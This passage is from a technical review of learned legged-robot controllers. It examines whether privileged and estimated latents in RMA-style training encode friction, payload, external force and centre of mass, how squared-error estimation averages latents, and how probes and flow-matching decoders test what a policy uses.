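| Force | The external force on the trunk over the last ten control steps, or 0.2 seconds |
| Terrain | 187 ground heights below the trunk |
| State | Trunk velocity and mass, centre of mass, ground friction, foot forces, and contacts at the thighs and calves |

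The student's single history encoder reads one second of sensor data and learns to imitate the teacher's actions and all three of its latents.

In a test on the real robot, someone kicked the Go1 from the front as it walked at 1 metre per second. All three entries of the force latent stayed near zero before the kick, changed when it landed and returned to zero afterwards. Xiao and colleagues attribute these values to the force encoder, but that encoder needs the true force as input, which the real robot can't measure, so the values presumably come from the student's history encoder. The plot of these values is better evidence than RMA's in that it shows every entry of the force latent and a return to the starting value. However, the kick also stopped the robot abruptly, and tripping over a cable might produce much the same trace.

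Xiao and colleagues then had a simulated robot walk on flat ground at a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second while a constant force of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 newtons pulled it backwards. A t-SNE map of the latents has a separate region for each force. According to the caption, this shows that the student is aware of the disturbance. But the text describes the latents as encodings of privileged terrain, state and force information, which only the teacher's encoders can produce. If the map shows the teacher's latents, the force was among the inputs, and the separate regions show only that the encoders didn't discard it.

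The map also combines all three latents. A steady backward pull can reduce the trunk's speed and change the foot forces, both of which are inputs to the state encoder. The five regions could therefore appear even if the force latent contributed nothing.

Xiao and colleagues next examined the latents separately. They applied a force of 20 newtons to the robot from one of four directions and computed the correlation between each direction and each latent entry. Forward forces correlate positively with all three entries of the force latent, and backward forces correlate negatively. The correlations for left and right forces also have opposite signs for each entry.

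Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If each direction is a yes-or-no variable, exactly one of the four is 1 at every time step, so they always add up to 1. A constant has no covariance with anything, so the four covariances with any latent entry must add up to zero, and so must the correlations if the four trials are equally long. An entry that correlates positively with forward forces must then correlate negatively with at least one other direction. The arithmetic doesn't require forward to oppose backward or left to oppose right, so it is still informative that they consistently do.

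Some entries of the state latent also correlate with the direction of the force. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the changes in trunk velocity and foot contact that a push causes. Their explanation seems right, since a robot walking steadily against a backward force of 20 newtons needs an extra 20 newtons of forward force from its feet on average. Foot forces are an input to the state encoder, so a probe might recover the push from the state latent alone.

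In the teacher, a separate encoder computes the force latent from only the recent external force, so a change in friction or trunk mass can't alter it while the force stays the same. The other latents can still contain information about the force, because encoders are named for their inputs, and the inputs of different encoders can depend on each other.

The student lacks even the one-sided guarantee, because one network computes everything from the same joint and trunk readings. Training varied the trunk's mass by up to 1 kilogram either way, and the vertical force by up to 10 newtons. One kilogram weighs 9.8 newtons, so the two have almost the same effect on a robot standing still. If its legs carry an extra 10 newtons and the encoder has no other information, the best estimate under squared error is about 5 newtons of external force and half a kilogram of extra mass. Part of a payload's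 weight would then be estimated as an external force. If the forces in training were brief, the duration of the load could help to distinguish a payload from an external force.

A probe can separate two properties that move a latent in different directions, even if both affect every entry. Xiao and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a single privileged encoder makes it impossible to tell changes caused by a force from changes caused by other variables. Their single-encoder version did walk too unstably on the real robot to complete the impact tests, which is a good practical argument for separate encoders but doesn't show what the single latent contained.

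### A force estimate in newtons

The encoder in *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* avoids much of this uncertainty because its force output has units. The encoder outputs force, velocity and ten unlabelled numbers. The reinforcement learning loss trains all of them, and a regression loss also trains the force and velocity outputs to match the simulator's true values. During training, the simulator applies forces of up to 70 newtons to the trunk of a simulated Go1 in random directions and changes them every 11 seconds.

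The developers, at Tsinghua University, tested the estimator in simulation with steady forces of −50 to 50 newtons along one axis at a time. Averaged over time, the root mean square error per force component was between 1.44 and 2.83 newtons. These errors are small compared with the forces in training, which have a standard deviation of about 23 newtons along any one axis.

The averages include the two axes on which no force acted. If all the error fell on the loaded axis, the error there would be √3 times the average, or up to 4.9 newtons. The developers also removed outlying time points before averaging, and the test used flat ground, fixed friction, no added mass and no sensor noise. The errors are likely to be larger in ordinary use.

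On the real robot, they compared the estimates with known loads while it stood still:

| Load on the standing Go1 | Reference | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-kilogram dumbbell on the back | 49 N | 45.9 N | 6.3% |
| Pull along the trunk's long axis | 41 N | 39.7 N | 3.2% |
| Sideways pull | 45 N | 50.1 N | 11.3% |

After the dumbbell was in place, the estimate took about a second to settle. The encoder's history covers only 0.18 seconds, so most of this delay must come from something else. The developers attribute it to the combined response of the robot and the estimator. The robot also walked with 8.5 kilograms strapped under its trunk, but the developers had no reference measurement of the force during walking, so this trial doesn't show how accurate the estimate was.

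These results concern an output trained to match a force. Friction varied between 0.5 and 1.25 in training but had no output of its own, so if information about friction helps the policy, it would most likely be in the ten unlabelled numbers. Those numbers may also contain a second copy of the force, since nothing in the loss discourages that. As with Xiao and colleagues' encoders, training one output to represent a property doesn't prevent other outputs from encoding it too.

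### Payload, push or shifted centre of mass

The Tsinghua estimator doesn't classify a load as a payload or a person pulling on a leash, and its developers acknowledge that they can't guarantee unique identification. How well could any encoder tell the two apart?

Standing still on level ground gives some clues. Take a 12-kilogram quadruped whose trunk is 0.3 metres above the floor. The following disturbances change the forces on its feet in different ways:

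| Disturbance | Total weight on the feet | Front and hind legs | Horizontal force needed at the feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg at the centre of the trunk | 49 N more | Balance unchanged | None |
| 5 kg, 10 cm forward of the centre | 49 N more | More weight on the front | None |
| Centre of mass 4.2 cm further forward, no added mass | Unchanged | More weight on the front | None |
| Backward push of 20 N on the trunk | Unchanged | More weight on the hind legs | 20 N |

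The off-centre load and the shifted centre of mass both tip the robot forward with a moment of 4.9 newton-metres, but only the load adds weight. The push exerts a moment of 6 newton-metres about the feet. Moving the centre of mass backwards by about 5 centimetres would produce the same moment, but without the horizontal force that the feet have to resist during a push.

A blind robot without force sensors has to infer friction, payload and the properties of its own body from how its joints lag behind their commands. As in the earlier example with the A1, uncertain motor strength makes the total weight hard to judge, but the robot can judge more reliably how that weight is split between its front and hind legs.

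A constant downward pull has the same effect as a centred payload in this posture, so the robot has to move to distinguish them. The Tsinghua developers write the force that a payload of mass m exerts on the robot as

ξ = m Rᵀ (g − a)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, a is the payload's own acceleration, and Rᵀ converts the result to the robot's axes. A 5-kilogram load presses down with 59 newtons when the trunk accelerates upwards at 2 metres per second squared, and with 39 newtons when it accelerates downwards at the same rate. A constant pull of 49 newtons would not change with the trunk's motion. A network could therefore recognise a payload by how its force varies as the trunk bounces, if the sensors are good enough and the bounce is large enough.

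The Tsinghua encoder had no opportunity to learn this, because its training varied the applied force but not the robot's mass. It also doesn't output the moment, so its output can't show that a load sits too far forward. Newer designs include more of these quantities. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) trains one recurrent network to estimate how a payload changes the trunk's inertial properties, and another to produce an unlabelled latent. The policy's inputs in *Feeling Through the Load* (2026) include the payload force itself and a privileged latent computed from the payload's properties and contacts. A recurrent module learns to recover this latent from the robot's observations. Probing either paper's latent for mass, position and force would show whether it encodes them separately.

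### A biped's centre of mass

A decoding result exists for the centre of mass, but it comes from a two-legged robot, Cassie. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) describes recurrent controllers that have no privileged latent and learn by reinforcement alone. The researchers trained ten controllers while varying 61 physical parameters, including the damping and mass of the joints and the position of the pelvis's centre of mass, and ten more with all parameters fixed. They then fitted decoder networks to predict the parameters from a controller's memory.

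The average error for the forward position of the pelvis's centre of mass was 1.77 millimetres with varied training and 2.99 millimetres with fixed training. Varied training gave no advantage for most other parameters. The researchers suggest that the controllers became robust to joint mass and damping, but had to track the centre of mass because it varied so widely.

This comparison is a good control because a controller trained without a shifted centre of mass still responds to one, and its memory contains the resulting motion. The decoder can pick up information from this motion even though training did not require the controller to keep it. So only the improvement from 2.99 to 1.77 millimetres can be evidence that varied training changed what the memory contains. Even this is uncertain, because controllers with fixed training fell much sooner in simulated robustness tests. If they also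 fell while producing the decoder's data, their recordings would contain more falling and less walking.

The size of the errors is puzzling too. In training, the centre of mass varied over a range of 31 centimetres. If all positions were equally likely, always guessing the middle would give an average error of 7.75 centimetres, so an error of 1.77 millimetres would be very small. But the paper also gives an average error of 30.8%, which is consistent with 1.77 millimetres only if many of the true positions were within a few millimetres of zero. The test may have used a narrower range, or the units may be wrong.

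Leakage between training and test data is another possibility. The decoder had 40,000 data points for training and 10,000 for testing, but the paper doesn't mention separating them by episode. If steps from the same episode were in both sets, both errors would be too small. Leakage would also explain why the decoder could make rough guesses about other parameters whether or not they had varied in training.

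### Damaged joints and different bodies

A broken or weak motor should be easier to detect than a small payload, since it mainly changes the movement of one leg. *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots* (2024) studies quadrupeds whose joints fail electrically or mechanically, and includes a t-SNE map of the states of the robot's eight joints, rather than of a latent. The map can show that robots with different faults move differently, as the controller was meant to make them do, but it cannot show whether the network represents the fault itself.

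Maps of different robot bodies have a related problem. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), the latents of a policy that controls many robots form clusters for humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots, which divide further by the number of knee joints. A six-legged robot has more legs to sense and control than a quadruped, so the network doesn't have to infer this difference from how the robot walks. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* also reports a distinct cluster for each robot, but its model receives a description of the robot's body as an input. Neither map is evidence that a history encoder can work out an unknown body from its motion.

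### The measurements by property

The table lists the most direct evidence for each property. "None found" means that the search found no such measurement for a quadruped's latent, though one may exist.

| Property | Robot | Design | Result | Controls or reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | A1 | RMA's estimated latent | Two of eight entries shift on oil in one run; probe score: none found | None found |
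| Friction | Go1 | Output trained on true friction (Margolis and colleagues) | Loss 53% lower when the robot moves so as to feel friction | Ordinary walking; force gauge outdoors |
| Payload mass | A1 | RMA's estimated latent | Two of eight entries shift under 5 kg in one run; probe score: none found | None found |
| External force | ANYmal | Decoder on latent and current observation (Lee and colleagues) | Pictures of single episodes; score: none found | None found |
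| External force | Go1 | Separate privileged encoders (Xiao and colleagues) | t-SNE map and correlations; probe score: none found | Same terrain and commands |
| External force | Go1 | Output trained on true force (Tsinghua) | Error of 1.44 to 2.83 N in simulation | True force; known loads when standing |
| Centre of mass | Quadruped | Any latent | None found | None found |
| Centre of mass | Cassie, a biped | Memory of a recurrent controller | Error of 1.77 mm | 2.99 mm with fixed training |
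| Motor strength | Quadruped | Any latent | None found | None found |
| Joint damage | Quadruped | Any latent | None found; the t-SNE map shows joint states | None found |

Margolis and colleagues' friction estimator and the Tsinghua force estimator have the best scores because researchers trained them to estimate friction and force. In manipulation research, probes scored well at predicting a hidden centre of mass with SCOUT's robot arm, but an arm that handles one bar at a time faces an easier problem than a walking robot.

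SWAQ would be convenient for filling some of the gaps, since Pan and colleagues already have the probes and the simulator. Its decoder is not trained to predict friction or mass, and the probe results they discuss concern the robot's motion and the terrain. But their training varied friction, the mass of the robot's links, joint friction and motor stiffness, so the simulator has the labels a probe would need.

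The ranges allow rough predictions of probe scores. The static friction coefficient is at least 0.7, so a gait that never needs a force ratio above 0.3 would not reveal its value, and a probe for it should score close to 0. Link mass varied by 20% either way, whereas motor stiffness varied from half to double its normal value. A standing robot's sag depends on the ratio of mass to stiffness. If one random factor applied to all links and another to all motors, stiffness would account for about 92% of the variance in sag on a logarithmic scale, and mass for about 8%. A probe that relied only on sag would then score about 0.92 for stiffness and 0.08 for mass. With a separate factor for each motor, mass would be easier to read. Walking provides other clues, such as how quickly a swinging leg responds, so a mass score well above these predictions would suggest that the network uses more than joint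 sag.

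## Does the estimated latent match the privileged latent it imitates?

On a real robot, researchers can probe only ẑ, the history encoder's estimate of the privileged latent z. RMA trains the encoder with squared error, so when half a second of walking leaves the floor or the load uncertain, ẑ tends toward the average of the z values consistent with that history.

### What squared error produces

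Take all the moments in training that share the same history h. The true z differs among them, because different floors and loads can produce the same readings, but the encoder has to output the same ẑ for all of them. Let z̄(h) be the average of z over these moments. The expected error then splits into two parts:

E[‖ẑ − z‖² | h] = ‖ẑ − z̄(h)‖² + E[‖z − z̄(h)‖² | h]

The cross term vanishes because z − z̄(h) averages to zero for a given h. The encoder can bring ‖ẑ − z̄(h)‖² down to zero by outputting the average, z̄(h). The remaining term is the variance of z given h, which doesn't depend on ẑ, so more training, more simulated data or a larger network can't reduce it. A longer history or a more informative gait can, because either changes h.

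Suppose a teacher uses a latent with a single number, z = 1 on slippery ground and z = −1 on firm ground. The robot's feet have held so far, and 20% of the training moments with this history came from slippery ground. The best output under squared error is

ẑ = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

The teacher never produced this value. The error is 1.6 on slippery ground and 0.4 on firm ground, so even a perfectly trained encoder would have an expected squared error of 0.2 × 2.56 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.64.

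The 20% in this example depends on how often the simulator produced slippery floors, so an encoder trained on different ranges would give a different ẑ for the same history. Averaging also makes ẑ vary less than z, because the variance of z is the variance of z̄(h) plus the average variance that remains in z once the history is known. A narrower spread in ẑ over many episodes therefore doesn't by itself mean that the encoder is poorly trained.

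### Why the average can mislead the policy

In the example, reinforcement learning adjusted the base policy only at z = 1 and z = −1. At z = −0.6, the network interpolates in a way that was never tested against the reward. The resulting gait may be a reasonable compromise, but the training doesn't ensure this.

The problem is milder in RMA, because friction varies continuously in its simulator and z probably takes many intermediate values. The policy may then treat −0.6 as a floor with medium grip, even if the history is compatible only with very good or very poor grip. Because z has eight numbers, an average can also be a value that no training condition produced, just as the average of points on a circle lies inside it.

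A policy that responds smoothly to −0.6 could still choose the wrong gait. Suppose a brisk gait earns 10 points on firm ground and loses 50 on slippery ground, where the robot falls, while a careful gait earns 7 on both. With a 20% chance of slippery ground, the brisk gait averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or −2 points, so the robot should walk carefully. But −0.6 is much closer to the firm-ground latent, so a policy that interpolates will walk almost briskly. The teacher always received the true ground condition as input, so its training never rewarded walking carefully under uncertainty or taking a small step to test the ground.

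Lee and colleagues also train the student to imitate the teacher's actions, but this doesn't remove the problem. Squared error on actions favours the average of the teacher's actions. That average may differ from the action produced by the average latent, but neither is necessarily the careful gait.

### Retraining the policy on the estimates

One remedy is to leave ẑ as it is and adapt the policy to it. Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) did this for the biped Cassie in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*. Their encoder compresses 147 numbers of privileged information, including friction and link masses, to eight. The history encoder reads 70 steps, about two seconds. They report that its error stayed too high during training and attribute this to parts of z that can't be inferred from the history, but they don't give the size of the error.

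Their method, A-RMA, adds a third phase to RMA. They freeze the history encoder and continue training the policy with reinforcement learning, giving it ẑ instead of z. In the example with two floors, the policy could learn that −0.6 means a one-in-five chance of slipping, and walk carefully. The table shows their results in simulation, where episodes lasted at most 20 seconds.

| Controller | Mean time to fall | Return | Mean jerk |
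|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | 11.4 s | 273.6 | 0.92 |
| A-RMA | 14.0 s | 335.8 | 0.30 |
| A-RMA with privileged information | 14.2 s | 340.0 | 0.28 |
| A-RMA with its first estimate kept for the whole episode | 7.1 s | 158.5 | 0.64 |

A-RMA closes 93% of the gap in time to fall between RMA and the version with privileged information. Freezing the estimate harms performance (last row), which helps rule out the possibility that the policy learned to ignore an unreliable input.

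These averages come from only ten episodes per controller. A-RMA's policy also had 2,000 extra training iterations, or about 131 million simulated steps, so some of the improvement may come from longer training alone. One could check this by giving RMA's policy the same extra training with the true z and then testing it with ẑ.

The third phase improves the walking but keeps the encoder frozen, so it doesn't train ẑ to match z any better. The match may even get worse, because the encoder learned from the old policy's jerkier gait and now receives histories from a smoother one. The policy also learns to respond to ẑ in this phase, so the original z is no longer a good guide to how the policy uses ẑ.

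### Moving the privileged latent towards the estimate

Fu, Cheng and Pathak (2022), in *Deep Whole-Body Control*, change z instead. Their robot is a Go1 quadruped with an arm on its back, and its latent has 20 numbers. They call the part of z that the history encoder can't reproduce the realizability gap, and they train both encoders and the policy together to reduce it. In the notation used here, their loss is

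L = −J + λ‖z − sg[ẑ]‖ + ‖sg[z] − ẑ‖

J is the reinforcement learning objective. The stop-gradient operator sg[·] treats its argument as a constant during training. The term ‖sg[z] − ẑ‖ therefore pulls only the estimate towards the privileged latent, as in RMA, while λ‖z − sg[ẑ]‖ pulls only the privileged latent towards the estimate. This second term penalizes the privileged encoder for putting anything into z that the history can't predict. The weight λ rises linearly from 0 to 1 during training. With λ fixed at 0 and the history encoder trained only afterwards, the method becomes RMA.

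Fu and colleagues compared the methods in simulation, with payloads, friction and motor strengths that partly lay outside the training ranges:

| Controller | Average distance between z and ẑ | Survival | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No latent, domain randomisation only | Not applicable | 95.8% | 0.46 |
| RMA | 0.31 | 95.2% | 0.44 |
| Joint training | 0.0002 | 97.4% | 0.39 |

With the true z as input, the jointly trained policy survived in 97.8% of cases, compared with 98.3% for a policy trained without the penalty. The penalty therefore lowered the privileged version's survival rate by 0.5 percentage points, but the deployable version's rate was 2.2 points higher than RMA's, so the penalty is worth using if the aim is to walk.

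The distance may have fallen from 0.31 to 0.0002 because the privileged encoder dropped whatever the history couldn't predict, which is the intended effect. But the distance would also fall if both latents got smaller. Dividing z and ẑ by 1,000 and multiplying the policy's weights on them by 1,000 would make the distance 1,000 times smaller without changing how the robot walks. The comparison doesn't include the variance of z, so it can't separate these two explanations.

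Their formula also uses plain distances rather than squared ones, which changes what the encoder learns under uncertainty. For a latent with one number, the best output is then the median of z instead of its mean. In the example with two floors, the median is −1, the value the teacher uses for the firm floor. ẑ would stay at that value until slippery ground became more likely than not. An encoder trained this way may fit familiar latent values better but give less warning of an unlikely danger.

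Joint training also affects how to interpret a probe's results. In RMA, z reflects the information a fully informed policy learned to keep. After joint training, friction may be missing from z because the history rarely reveals it, even if a fully informed policy would have used it. So if a probe finds no friction in either latent, friction may still be useful for walking, and a slip might still have revealed it.

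### The risk of collapse

The two alignment terms have a trivial solution in which both encoders output the same constant for every floor and load, so z and ẑ match exactly but contain no information. Only the reinforcement learning objective discourages this, and only to the extent that the latent improves the reward. If λ is large before the policy has learned to use z, the encoders may converge to a constant and leave a policy that walks the same way everywhere. Starting λ at 0 gives the latent time to become useful.

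Complete collapse seems unlikely in Fu and colleagues' controller, because it followed commands better than a policy without a latent. Partial collapse is harder to rule out, because a property that improves the reward only slightly could disappear from both latents with hardly any effect on survival.

Mousa, Karavis and colleagues (2025), in *TAR*, avoid the constant solution by changing the loss. They train a Go1 and a Go2 with a privileged encoder and a recurrent history encoder. A small network predicts the next latent, z⁺, from the robot's current latent and action. The loss compares z⁺ with the privileged encoder's next latent, z, and with a latent z⁻ from a robot that is walking under different conditions:

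L = max(0, ‖z − z⁺‖² − ‖z − z⁻‖² + α)

If all latents are equal, both distances are zero and the loss stays at the margin α, so a constant latent is no longer a solution. The loss doesn't require a close match either, because the encoder only has to place its own condition closer than other conditions by at least α. With α = 1, the loss reaches zero when the squared distance to the prediction is 4 and the squared distance to the other robot's latent is 5.

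Such a loss still can't add information that the history lacks. Mousa and colleagues report faster training and better walking in unfamiliar conditions, which suggests that the relative comparison is enough for control. Neither result measures how much z and ẑ have in common.

### Can the estimate be better than the original?

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* that a difference between ẑ and z, treated so far as an error, can help. They reimplemented RMA for four simulated bodies that are standard in reinforcement learning, and they report that the history-based phase often earned higher returns than the phase with true parameters. For example, on Walker2d, a two-legged body that moves in a plane, the history-based phase earned 4930 and the phase with true parameters earned 3389.

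The results in their tables are much less clear. The figure of 4930 doesn't appear in those tables, where the matching entry is 4139. The table below gives the returns for all four bodies, first averaged over five parameter sets from the training range, then with the tested property (mass or damping) at its normal value.

| Body | Five sets, true parameters | Five sets, history | Normal value, true parameters | Normal value, history |
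|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1800 | 1678 | 2545 | 3102 |
| Walker2d | 3132 | 3194 | 3389 | 4139 |
| HalfCheetah | 6713 | 6636 | 9589 | 9281 |
| Ant | 3818 | 4108 | 3182 | 1033 |

In each test, each phase is ahead on two bodies. On Ant, the only four-legged body, the order reverses between the tests. On Walker2d, the standard deviations of the returns over the five sets are 1127 and 1382, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 800. If the other test was similarly noisy, an advantage of 750 could easily be due to chance.

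Xu and colleagues argue that a history has the advantage because it records momentary events, such as a slipping foot, that the policy can react to, whereas the true parameters are fixed labels. This is plausible for an encoder that learns together with its policy. It fits RMA less well, because RMA trains the history encoder to output z, which stays constant as long as the parameters do. Any trace of a momentary slip in ẑ therefore counts as an error in training. The policy also learned with a constant z within each set of conditions, so it was never trained to respond to brief changes in the latent, and any benefit from them would be accidental.

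Differences in training could also explain the result. The first phase uses reinforcement learning, while the history encoder is trained by regression on 400,000 simulated steps. The paper doesn't report whether each history encoder ran with the same policy that supplied its targets. If the policies came from separate training runs, the comparison may reflect which runs went well. If the policy was the same, averaging could still help. The policy with true parameters did badly on some sets, so an estimate closer to the middle may have replaced latents the policy handled poorly with ones it handled better.

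Testing these explanations would require running one trained policy with each of four inputs: the true z, the normal ẑ, ẑ averaged over the episode, and the overall mean of z. If momentary events matter, the normal ẑ should perform better than its episode average. If the benefit comes from averaging, the episode average should do just as well, and the overall mean might too. For legged robots with a learned latent, the evidence favours the privileged version, which did better than RMA on Cassie and on the Go1 with an arm, and slightly better in RMA's own tests.

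Xu and colleagues also blame averaging for one of RMA's weaknesses. They write that when conditions change partway through the history, the encoder outputs an average of the old and new latents. Minimizing squared error produces this average if the history doesn't show when the change happened. To test this weakness, they rescaled the parameters by up to 10% every 200 steps. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, RMA's return stayed within 2% of its value under constant conditions, so the averaging did little harm there. On Ant, the return fell from 1033 to 623, but RMA had already done badly there under constant conditions.

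### An encoder with no latent to copy

Xu and colleagues' method, LDG (Latent Dynamics Geometries), has no privileged latent. Its encoder turns the last 50 steps into three numbers, or five for Ant. It learns from the reward, next-state prediction, and a contrastive loss that pulls together the latents of histories recorded under the same parameters and pushes the others apart. Training uses only which histories share parameters, not the parameter values. Here too, a loss that only pulled latents together would allow the encoder to give every history the same latent.

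In one experiment, they varied mass during training but kept joint damping fixed. When they varied damping in tests, a t-SNE map of the latents still showed the damping values in order. Their explanation is that high damping and high mass both resist motion, so the encoder places unfamiliar damping on a scale it learned from mass. They add that this fails if the property varied in training affects the motion much less than the one varied in tests.

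The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the result less useful for identifying damping. A latent can order a property's values without distinguishing that property from others. If mass and damping share a scale in this latent, a probe trained to read mass from it would give a higher mass when joint damping increases.

Another of their maps, made with Walker2d at several masses, comes close to showing RMA's mismatch directly. The latents from RMA's history encoder are scattered, with no clear order or boundaries between masses. If everything else was constant, the privileged encoder gives a single z for each mass, so any scatter within one mass must be estimation error. But t-SNE distorts distances, so the map can't show how large the error is compared with the differences between masses.

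### How to measure the match

The distance between z and ẑ means little unless we know how much z varies. A better measure is the R-squared of each latent entry, with ẑ as the prediction and z as the truth.

RMA's distance of 0.31 in the tests by Fu and colleagues could mean a worthless estimate or a nearly perfect one, depending on how much the latent's entries vary. If each of the 20 entries had a standard deviation of 0.07, always guessing the mean would give the same typical distance (0.07 × √20 ≈ 0.31). If each standard deviation were 1, that distance would correspond to an R-squared of about 0.995.

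Scores for single entries depend on the latent's arbitrary coordinates. An overall score avoids this:

R²_latent = 1 − tr(Σ_z⁻¹ Σ_error) / d

Σ_z and Σ_error are the covariance matrices of z and of the error ẑ − z, with the average error assumed to be zero, and d is the number of entries in z. Applying the same invertible linear map to z and ẑ leaves the score unchanged, but the score weights all directions of the latent equally, including those the policy hardly uses.

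Researchers can include the policy by computing its action twice for the same state x and previous action a⁻, once with each latent:

D = E[‖π(x, a⁻, z) − π(x, a⁻, ẑ)‖²]

Suppose a knee's target angle changes by 2 radians for each unit of one latent entry. An error of 0.05 in that entry moves the target by 0.1 radian, which changes the torque by 5.5 newton-metres on the A1. An error of 0.5 in an entry that the policy does not use has no effect on the action. D compares single actions, so it can miss small differences that add up over several steps.

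Fitting a probe to z and applying it unchanged to ẑ tests whether the two latents represent a property in the same way. If the probe is linear and the encoder outputs the exact average of the z values compatible with the history, the probe's output on ẑ is the average of its outputs on those z values. In the example, if slippery ground has a friction coefficient of 0.2 and firm ground 0.8, the probe outputs 0.5 − 0.3z. At −0.6 it gives 0.68, the correct average for a 20% chance of slippery ground. A nonlinear probe may not give the correct average, because it was never trained on a latent of −0.6.

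This score is more useful alongside that of a new probe fitted to ẑ. If the new probe predicts friction well but the transferred one doesn't, ẑ encodes friction differently from z, and a policy trained only on z may respond wrongly to ẑ. Pan and colleagues report separate scores for true and reconstructed terrain, which is a related comparison for a controller without a teacher.

Published results include few of these measures:

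| Method | Distance between z and ẑ | Distance relative to the variance of z | Effect of the error on actions | Probe moved from z to ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMA on the A1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| A-RMA on Cassie | Called too high, no figure | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Joint training on a Go1 with an arm | 0.0002, against 0.31 for RMA | None found | None found | None found |
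| RMA on four simulated bodies (Xu and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The controllers' returns and survival rates show how the estimation error affects walking overall, but not which properties are estimated poorly. Most of the missing measures would take little work. RMA's second training phase stores both z and ẑ at every simulated step, so Kumar and colleagues could have computed the error relative to the variance of z without any new simulation.

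## Do the decoded properties explain what the controller does?

A high probe score for friction doesn't show that the policy acts on friction. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the latent and measure the effect on the action, or at least check whether the decoded properties would lead to the actions the policy takes.

### Information the policy ignores

SWAQ, the controller from Pan and colleagues, has 128 units in its last hidden layer. If a linear output layer turns these into a quadruped's twelve joint targets, the 128 numbers can change in at least 116 independent directions without changing any target. Terrain information is still present in this layer, but it could lie entirely in those directions and so have no effect on the joint targets.

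A policy may also ignore its latent because the current observation is enough. Li and colleagues saw this when they trained SCOUT to open doors. A partly open door shows which way it opens, so the policy could learn to rely on the current observation and ignore the latent. The network that encodes the outcomes of past actions then collapsed to a nearly constant output. They added a loss for reconstructing the door's movement from this output, and the success rate after five updates of the latent rose from 73% to 97%. A walking policy might similarly take the slope from the trunk's measured tilt and ignore the slope encoded in ẑ.

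*Learning adaptive manipulation of objects with revolute joint* (2023), a study of cabinet doors, divides the latent into a policy-aware and a policy-unaware part. It then fine-tunes the history encoder to reproduce the action the policy would take given the privileged latent, which emphasizes the part of the latent that the policy uses.

Studies of walking robots often don't distinguish between what a controller encodes and what it uses. Xiao and colleagues write that their separate encoders allow the robot to make decisions based on the latent features. Their evidence is that some latent entries correlate with the direction of a push, but that correlation could exist even if the policy ignored those entries.

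### One latent, many bodies

A latent can also determine the action without identifying the robot's body. *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (2023) argues for estimating a latent instead of physical parameters because a parameter's effect on the motion is more compact and general than its value. The method in *Learning Fast Adaptation with Meta Strategy Optimization* (2019) searches for the latent with which the policy performs best in the new environment, rather than inferring it from sensor readings. The policy uses that latent at every step, but the search never compares it with a mass or a friction coefficient.

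If several robot bodies require the same actions, a decoder that returns a single body will often return the wrong one. Returning many possible bodies avoids this problem, and researchers can then test whether those bodies explain the policy's actions.

### Decoding a quadrotor's latent

The most detailed study of this kind is on quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers, rather than walking robots. *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (Zhang, Zhang and Mueller, 2026) decodes an eight-number latent into a distribution over nineteen physical parameters: mass, arm length, thrust and torque coefficients, three rotational inertias, three drag coefficients, maximum rotor speed, the effectiveness of each motor, motor response time and three external torques.

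The policy receives inertial measurements and commands for thrust and rotation rate, and sets the four motor speeds 500 times a second. Zhang and colleagues trained it with the two-way alignment of z and ẑ that Fu and colleagues used for their Go1 with an arm. They also gave the policy ẑ instead of z increasingly often as training went on.

Several of the nineteen parameters are confounded, as a quadruped's payload and motor strength are. Averaging them one by one can give a body that fits none of the data. For example, a motor's full thrust is its thrust coefficient times the square of its maximum speed. In arbitrary units, a coefficient of 1 with a speed of 2 gives a thrust of 4, and so does a coefficient of 4 with a speed of 1. The average coefficient is 2.5 and the average speed is 1.5, which together give a thrust of 5.6, or 41% too much.

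Conditional flow matching avoids this by learning to turn random noise into plausible parameter sets. Zhang and colleagues first collected 20,000 pairs of parameters and latents from simulation. For each training example, they take one pair, with parameters θ₁ and latent ẑ, and draw nineteen random numbers θ₀ from a standard normal distribution. They then pick a random s between 0 and 0.95 and mix the two:

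θ_s = (1 − s) θ₀ + s θ₁ + σε

The last term is a little extra noise, with σ = 0.05. Without it, the mixture would move in a straight line from the noise to the true parameters as s rises from 0 to 1, with velocity θ₁ − θ₀. A network v receives the mixture, s and the latent, and learns to predict this velocity:

L = E[‖v(θ_s, s, ẑ) − (θ₁ − θ₀)‖²]

To decode a latent, they draw random noise and move it along the predicted velocity in 50 small steps. Each draw leads to a different body, and many draws together give the distribution of bodies for that latent.

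This loss is also a squared error, but it doesn't reduce the result to an average. For example, a single parameter might be equally likely to be −1 or 1 for a given latent. A regression would return the average, 0. In flow matching, if the mixture has reached 0.5 at s = 0.5, then, ignoring the extra noise, it came either from a true value of 1 and noise of 0, or from a true value of −1 and noise of 2. Noise near 0 is about 7.4 times as likely as noise near 2, so the first case has a probability of 88%. The best velocity estimate is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−3), or about 0.5, which moves the point towards 1. A point at −0.5 moves towards −1 in the same way, so the samples end up near the two real values.

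### Replaying the motor commands

Zhang and colleagues use a method they call action replay to test whether the decoded bodies account for the policy's actions. They take a recorded flight of a real 0.925-kilogram quadrotor and decode a body from the latent ten times a second. Each decoded body supplies the parameters of a conventional controller, which first computes the torque needed to correct the rotation rate:

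torque = J K (ω_cmd − ω)

Here ω_cmd and ω are the commanded and measured rotation rates, J contains the decoded inertias, and K is a fixed gain. The controller then uses the decoded mass, arm length, and propeller and motor properties to compute the four motor speeds that would give this torque and the commanded thrust. Zhang and colleagues compare these speeds with the ones the policy commanded at the same moments.

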